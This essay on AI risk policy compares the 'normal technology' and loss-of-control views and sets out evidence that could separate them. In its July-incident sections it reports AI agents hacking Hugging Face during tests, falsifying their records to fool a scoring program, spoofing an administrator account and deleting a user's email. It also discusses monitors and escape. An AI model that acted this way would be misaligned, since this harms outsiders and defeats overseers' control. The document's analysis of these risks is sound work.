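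Kapoor and Narayanan's underestimate of AI's progress in cybersecurity affects the means claim. Faster progress leaves engineers less time to adapt their methods, and an agent would need hacking skills to get around most of those methods. Kapoor and Narayanan say they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies and governments make the right investments. The means claim therefore still holds, but only if they make those investments, which is a question of uptake.

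A supporter of the ordinary-risk view could reply that this is unsurprising, since mine owners and meatpackers also neglected basic precautions until someone made them stop. Careless AI companies would then be another way in which AI is normal. This reply is probably correct, and it is consistent with the claim that agentic AI risks are the same kind as other technology risks. But it makes the word "ordinary" less reassuring, because unsafe competition in mining and meatpacking lasted from the nineteenth century into the twentieth, according to the dates in the 2025 essay.

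### Liability, standards and resilience

Liability is the remedy that acts most directly on *s*. The 2025 essay preferred it to predicting risks, but warned that courts may be unable to establish what caused a harm and that the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful work. The incidents of 2026 suggest that causation is easier to establish for some agent accidents, because agents leave long records of what they did. But those records belong to the company that ran the agents, so victims would need a right to see them.

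In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) expects the ignored emails to be the main evidence if anyone sues OpenAI over its agents. He compares the case to the scandal over the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank was prone to catching fire, and predicts high punitive damages. A company that expects such a lawsuit has a good reason to act on written warnings, but also a reason to discourage employees from writing them. Liability therefore works better alongside legal protection for people who raise concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor included whistleblower protections among the policies they thought would help however AI develops.

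Organisational standards can work before anyone is hurt. A standard might require a company to run its monitors during every test of a capable agent, or to name someone outside the product team who can stop a test. Such requirements suit the failures at OpenAI well, but somebody has to check that companies comply. Knight Capital, for example, lacked trading controls that the law already required. In the United States, outsiders depend heavily on what AI companies choose to tell them. OpenAI voluntarily published its technical report and let independent investigators in (Newton, 2026, *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*), but another company could have disclosed much less.

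Resilience would help even if some companies ignored every standard. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, and help for defenders who want to use AI. Better defended servers would protect people from an escaped agent whoever owned it, including one released by criminals or by a developer in another country. But resilience requires action by far more people than a liability law, which needs one legislature and some courts. Thousands of organisations would have to work on protecting hospitals, schools, power grids and small companies, and many of them cannot afford a security specialist.

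### Slower development and limits on release

Supporters of a slowdown think these remedies will come too late. Newton's case for a slowdown draws heavily on Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident. She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. She expects that within about six months the best agents will be able to run a hidden, lasting operation of their own on a developer's computers, and might bring newer models into it. Her argument depends on agents becoming much more ambitious and deceptive, as well as more capable, and one incident can't show how likely that is. But if she is roughly right about the timing, most new laws would take effect only after the danger had arrived.

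Limits on AI development have support inside the industry. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing AI development. Mills reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. Mills also reports that Anthropic's head of alignment endorsed a warning that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

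These statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that markets reward safety. If a better reputation made caution profitable, each company could slow down alone, without a rule binding its competitors. Leading companies may have selfish reasons to favour limits, because a slowdown could protect their lead. Still, their statements are consistent with the calculation in which a week's delay costs a company more than it can expect to save by making an accident less likely. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, likewise argue that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it.

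Slower development and limits on release address different dangers, though people often discuss them together. A limit on release keeps a capable model away from criminals and careless customers. It doesn't prevent the model from attacking outsiders during its developer's own tests, and it could increase that danger if the company then used the model more heavily internally. Slower development also affects the developer's own work and gives engineers time to build controls before they need them, but this helps only if companies use the time for safety work.

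### The argument about "extraordinary" intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan set out their objections to strong government restrictions in an exchange with the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson (2026) addressed their question of whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed with them that its effects on jobs would be slow, but disagreed about its risks. He argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this could justify extraordinary rules to keep companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

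In their reply, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say an intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts an activity because of expected rather than past harm, burdens someone other than the person directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger its justification should be.

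Kapoor and Narayanan think attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands would lead to all three. Efforts to limit nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. To enforce a limit, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to other capable models, and perhaps eventually the publication of research.

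Governments have overreached in this way before. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose every limit. They regard controls on chip exports as modest and think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

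Kapoor and Narayanan's reply concerns misuse and appeared before the July incidents. Its three features of extraordinary intervention lead to a different answer for agents that act without anyone directing them. A law requiring AI companies to monitor hacking tests and keep the agents off the open internet would have none of these features, because the harm has already happened, the company running the test is directly responsible for it, and the legislature would be following the normal process. A law that temporarily stopped a company from training larger models would be precautionary, but even that law would fall on the party whose own agents might do the damage. Someone could therefore accept their whole case against extraordinary intervention and still support strict rules for AI developers.

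In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have not followed their recommendations. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and private organisations to cooperate, and they write that decades of added procedures and veto points have left the US government bad at this. The two sides of the AI debate agree about transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but Kapoor and Narayanan could find no concrete federal action even on these. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily, and they warn that governments that neglect resilience may have to impose such restrictions.

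That is a serious problem for their proposal, because by their own account the remedy they prefer is the one American institutions are least able to carry out. They reply that restrictions would also fail in the end, because a cheaper way to train models could defeat them overnight and leave society with no other defence. These points can both be true, and the practical conclusion would be to use restrictions to gain a few months for building defences, which is close to what they say about testing before release.

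### The position of November 2026

Kapoor and colleagues set out their current position most fully in November, when they announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected.

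Kapoor and colleagues place their position on a chart with two axes: how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the human and institutional bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI executives take only the power seriously, expecting superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, while people who want to protect existing professions and institutions from AI take only the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and find few others who do.

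Kapoor and colleagues group some of the industry's harshest critics with its executives, because these critics concentrate on slowing improvements in AI and pay little attention to what happens downstream. This description fits people who think no institution could withstand a superintelligence, but it fits much less well those who want a slowdown because institutions are slow. They take the bottlenecks as seriously as Kapoor and colleagues do, but notice that bottlenecks delay safeguards as well as products. For example, a hospital that needs ten years to adopt an AI system may need just as long to set up defenses against one.

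## What each side says would change its mind

Both camps accept that institutions adapt slowly, but they disagree about how quickly agents will improve and whether people will see the danger early enough to act. Some of them have said what evidence would change their minds, and as of December 2026, part of it has begun to appear.

### What Narayanan told Cotra

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, which Asterisk magazine published in April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan discussed Narayanan's claim that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. For example, an agent that books travel has to learn partly from mistakes it makes with real customers, and few customers want it to practise on them. Narayanan therefore expects much of the learning to happen inside real organisations, at whatever pace they allow.

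He told Cotra that it would count against his view if training on games and simulations carried over to messier work. The best demonstration would be a real-world skill that developers had built almost entirely in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also be impressed by an agent that could reliably do someone's shopping, even if it was far too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He agreed that his view would change greatly if a general assistant that could send emails and book flights out of the box appeared in 2025 or 2026.

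The attack on Hugging Face looks like a partial example of the first, since agents working on laboratory exercises broke into a real company. But hacking is a favourable case, because a practice server closely resembles a real one and a failed attempt has little consequence for the agent, whereas a botched wedding is expensive. OpenClaw comes fairly close to the assistant, because people already let it handle their email, but its deletion of Summer Yue's messages suggests that it is still not reliable.

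Cotra also asked whether any AI capability would be so dangerous that people should hold off developing it. Narayanan answered that cybersecurity could convince him. If AI improvements helped attackers more than defenders, there might be a level of capability at which to hold back development. In April 2025 he saw no sign of this in any field. By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan thought it plausible that better agents would upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and wrote that the evidence, though not conclusive, called for urgent action. The evidence on the other points he discussed with Cotra has not changed as much.

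He had wanted someone to measure that balance regularly, with contests like the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US Defense Department's research agency held until 2016. There, AI systems attacked and defended whole computer systems, and the defenders had to respond within seconds. Without such a measure, each side can cite whichever break-ins or repairs support its case.

Narayanan named one situation in which he might support a pause. Cotra asked him to imagine a randomised trial showing that AI could guide high school students through making smallpox. He would rather tighten the screening of materials and customers, but could accept some form of pause if the evidence was compelling and openly available models were well behind the best ones. If they were not, attackers could use the open models anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan later estimated that open models are only months behind, so the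 second condition would be hard to meet.

Cotra suggested the last observation. Narayanan said it would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed if outsiders could see how AI companies use their own systems and found the companies letting AI lead teams, buy supplies and move large sums of money. Outsiders still see very little of this internal use. METR, where Cotra now works, is trying out assessments inside companies that would estimate the pace of their research, as she explained in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, but participation is voluntary.

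### Where the two camps' forecasts part

Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the people behind *AI 2027* to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. Members of both groups had looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed at a two-day workshop, and were surprised to find none.

Both camps think AI could match or beat human experts by 2027 or 2028 on the benchmarks that companies were already reporting. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. High benchmark scores or failed bookings would therefore be weak evidence for either camp.

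The two sides' forecasts differ on "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if anyone develops and deploys it within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI automates the research that produces better AI, known as recursive self-improvement.

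When *AI 2027* was published, three of its writers had median estimates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. A few months later they had moved these to 2030, 2035 and 2033, because of events since publication and improvements to their forecasting model. So evidence about the speed of AI progress does change their minds. It is less clear what would persuade them that very capable AI can be controlled, since nobody can test controls on such AI before it exists.

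The arrival of strong AGI would settle the argument, but too late to be much use to a government. The two groups said they were working together on measurements that could distinguish sooner between the futures they each expect.

### Predictions in the 2025 essay

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully" outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion. A large AI lead at either would refute that prediction. For forecasting, they admit that it is unclear how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as overconfidence. A small lead would probably start an argument about what counts as "meaningfully".

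They want strong evidence on persuasion, because people in many experiments give up little when they are persuaded. In one study, the subject lost only a £20 bonus, which went to charity, and people often give to charity without any AI. In a fair test, an AI would have to persuade people to really harm themselves, and researchers could hardly run such a test. Records of fraud may be better evidence.

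A third prediction was that AI would continue to spread slowly in work where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They want to know how much people use AI as well as how many use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

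By that standard, the AI Futures Project's figure that 76% of doctors use ChatGPT for clinical decisions doesn't refute the prediction, because it doesn't show how many decisions were involved or whether the doctors checked the answers. But slow adoption is less reassuring than it was in 2025, because the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had no customers.

### Two research papers by AI agents

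Of these questions, whether AI can automate AI research matters most for the timing of any threshold. AI has advanced quickly on research tasks where a computer can score the result, such as making a small model train faster. Kapoor and colleagues think it is falling further behind on open-ended questions, where researchers have to judge what would count as an answer.

They test this through CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* introduced. In its first test, an agent built and released an iPhone app. Agents did less well at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not look up the answers.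 Researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same problems, graded what the agents wrote.

One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, paid computing time for experiments and full web access.

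The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a reject and a strong reject. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors started with, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, which its grader called "a huge leap".

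AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent and broke the conference's page limit.

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty machines without help, although most of the colleagues Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The agents also gave up attractive claims when their results didn't support them, unlike the agents that tried to cheat in July. But one left an access token in its code repository, the kind of stray credential that another agent found and used at PocketOS.

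To check whether OpenClaw had caused the mistakes, the researchers gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. It made most of the same mistakes, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost nothing for writing.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Some of the researchers acknowledge that they are well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Companies have released stronger models since, so the result describes the agents of mid-2026.

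In October, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) found a similar pattern in five papers by agents that chose their own questions. Two newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed the papers and rated them higher for correctness than for novelty. Neither clearly recommended any of the papers for a conference's main track. AI reviewers are weaker judges than experts who know the problem, but these two did not share the human graders' stake in the result.

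In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan use Amdahl's law to explain why the missing skills matter. If AI does a share *p* of research *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose *k* is 100. If AI can speed up half of the work, research goes only about twice as fast. At 90% it goes about nine times as fast, and at 99% about 50 times. The formula supports their view as long as judgement and creativity remain slow. But it also shows how steady progress could produce a sudden acceleration, because most of the gain comes when AI takes over the last few parts of the job. Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat the test regularly, and an accepted paper would be an early sign that this was happening.

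### The continuity hypothesis

According to the continuity hypothesis, dangerous behaviour will appear in small, visible failures before it can do great harm. The means claim and the uptake claim both depend on this, because engineers can't adapt their methods to a danger they haven't seen, and companies and governments rarely act before something goes wrong.

Narayanan gave Cotra three reasons for believing the hypothesis. He expects progress to be continuous by default. He thinks researchers can make it more continuous by measuring the right things. And he fears that without the hypothesis, any policy could be justified, just as someone could call for costly preparations because aliens might land tomorrow. The third is a reason to want the hypothesis to be true, not evidence that it is. The second implies that its truth depends partly on what people do, and he accepted that if no warning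 came, the most likely explanation would be that researchers hadn't measured enough of the right things.

He also wants society to practise defending itself against weak systems. He would assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and build defences that grow stronger as the models do. If people rely on preventing escape, and the first model to escape is very strong, they will have had no practice.

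Cotra doubted that the warnings would come, because AI companies might use their best systems mainly to speed up their own research, and the public would not see the new abilities developing. Like the AI Futures Project, she also worried that misaligned systems might cooperate with one another. She would be less worried if AI needed billions of examples to learn each job, because the main harms would then appear in smaller forms first.

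### Two readings of July

Kapoor and Narayanan count the July incidents as support for the hypothesis, because the agents were bad at hiding their traces and the public reacted fiercely before any serious harm was done.

Cotra draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she said this might be the clearest warning of loss of control that people ever get. The agents did very sophisticated things but seemed uninterested in hiding them from humans. She expects later agents to pay more attention to people, perhaps because companies will train them on human judgements of their work. Such agents might run a hidden operation inside an AI company without attacking an outsider who would notice.

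If the agents were incompetent at hiding, their skill may improve gradually and people can watch it improve, but if they weren't trying, nobody knows how good they are. The transcripts support Cotra here. More than a dozen agents helped develop the method for falsifying their records, and the Dwarkesh Podcast reports her view that they could eventually make any command look like any other. They meant to use this skill on the scoring program, but it would be just as useful against people.

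Whether a small failure warns anyone besides the developer also depends on whether the developer discloses it. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the public did. The agents had even made an account under the administrator's name, replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Their reason is unknown, but the trick is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were too clumsy to deceive anyone.

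### How far one incident should move anyone

Even a striking incident settles little if both views made it fairly likely. Suppose someone gives even odds to the continuity hypothesis and to Cotra's fear that the warnings will soon stop. Suppose also that a visible and fairly harmless incident like July's had a 90% chance of happening if the hypothesis is true, and a 60% chance if Cotra is right, since she too would expect early agents to be careless. These figures are illustrative. The new odds are

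(50 × 0.9) : (50 × 0.6) = 45 : 30 = 60 : 40

The probability of continuity rises only from 50% to 60%. It would take eight independent incidents of this kind to push it above 95%, and incidents involving similar models at the same few companies are not independent.

A discovery that one view makes very unlikely can change the probabilities much more. Suppose an audit finds that agents have been running a hidden operation inside a company for months. If, again as an illustration, that had a 5% chance under continuity and a 50% chance under Cotra's view, the probability of continuity would fall from 60% to about 13%.

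### Observations that would separate the readings

Cotra wants researchers to run controlled experiments on the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI has locked away. One possible experiment, inferred from her argument rather than proposed by her, would be to repeat the July test in a sealed environment and remind some of the agents that people read their logs. It would support Kapoor and Narayanan's description if those agents remained easy to spot, and Cotra's if they became quiet.

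Later incidents could provide a second test, also inferred. The continuity view predicts that people will keep discovering misbehaviour while the damage is small. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes agents that break into systems or out of their test environments from agents that escape completely or secretly infiltrate an organisation. Only the first two had happened by October. The continuity view will look much stronger if someone catches the first full escape within hours, on a machine where the agent can do little. Cotra's reading will look much stronger if the first infiltration goes undiscovered for months.

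The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates incidents on a five-level scale of loss of control, which can be used to test the continuity argument. It placed three of the summer's incidents at the second level. If the continuity argument is right, a run of third-level incidents should occur before any incident reaches the fifth.

A year with few reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because agents that hide their misbehaviour well would also produce few reports. Companies can reduce this problem by planting harmless examples of misbehaviour and counting how many their monitors catch. If monitors find nine real cases and catch 90% of the planted ones, they have probably missed about one real case, but if they catch only 10%, they have probably missed about 81. This estimate assumes that real misbehaviour is as easy to spot as the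 planted kind, so it will be too low if agents are hiding what they do. METR has begun testing monitors in roughly this way.

### Where the observations stand

Most of the stated observations would count against the ordinary-risk view, partly because Cotra asked most of the questions and Narayanan gave most of the answers. Most are also about how fast progress is, and therefore whether engineers and governments will have time to respond. Few would show that the failures themselves are of a new kind.

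| Observation | Who named it | View it would favour | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build a real-world skill almost entirely in a laboratory | Narayanan | Threshold | Partly seen in hacking, where errors cost agents little |
| A reliable agent exists but costs too much to sell | Cotra and Narayanan | Threshold | Unproven; reliability rose more slowly than accuracy in models up to mid-2026 |
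| A general assistant works out of the box by the end of 2026 | Cotra and Narayanan | Threshold | People use such agents, but serious errors continue |
| AI helps attackers more than defenders | Narayanan | Threshold | Plausible but uncertain, according to Kapoor and Narayanan |
| AI companies hand broad decisions to AI | Cotra and Narayanan | Threshold | Outsiders can't see enough to judge |
| Someone deploys strong AGI by about 2035 | Asterisk | Threshold | Has not happened |
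| AI automates open-ended AI research | Asterisk | Threshold | Agents of mid-2026 failed in both cases that Kirgis and colleagues tested |
| AI clearly beats trained people at forecasting or harmful persuasion | Knight First Amendment Institute essay | Threshold | No agreed margin of victory, and persuasion is hard to test |
| AI spreads quickly in high-stakes work | Knight First Amendment Institute essay | Threshold | Disputed; many professionals use AI, but how much they rely on it is unclear |
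| AI continues to need vast data for each new job | Inferred from Cotra | Ordinary-risk | Unsettled |
| Agents hide when reminded that people are watching | Inferred | Threshold | Untested on the July research model |
| People catch the first full escape while it is small | Inferred | Ordinary-risk | No full escape by October, according to Sourbut |
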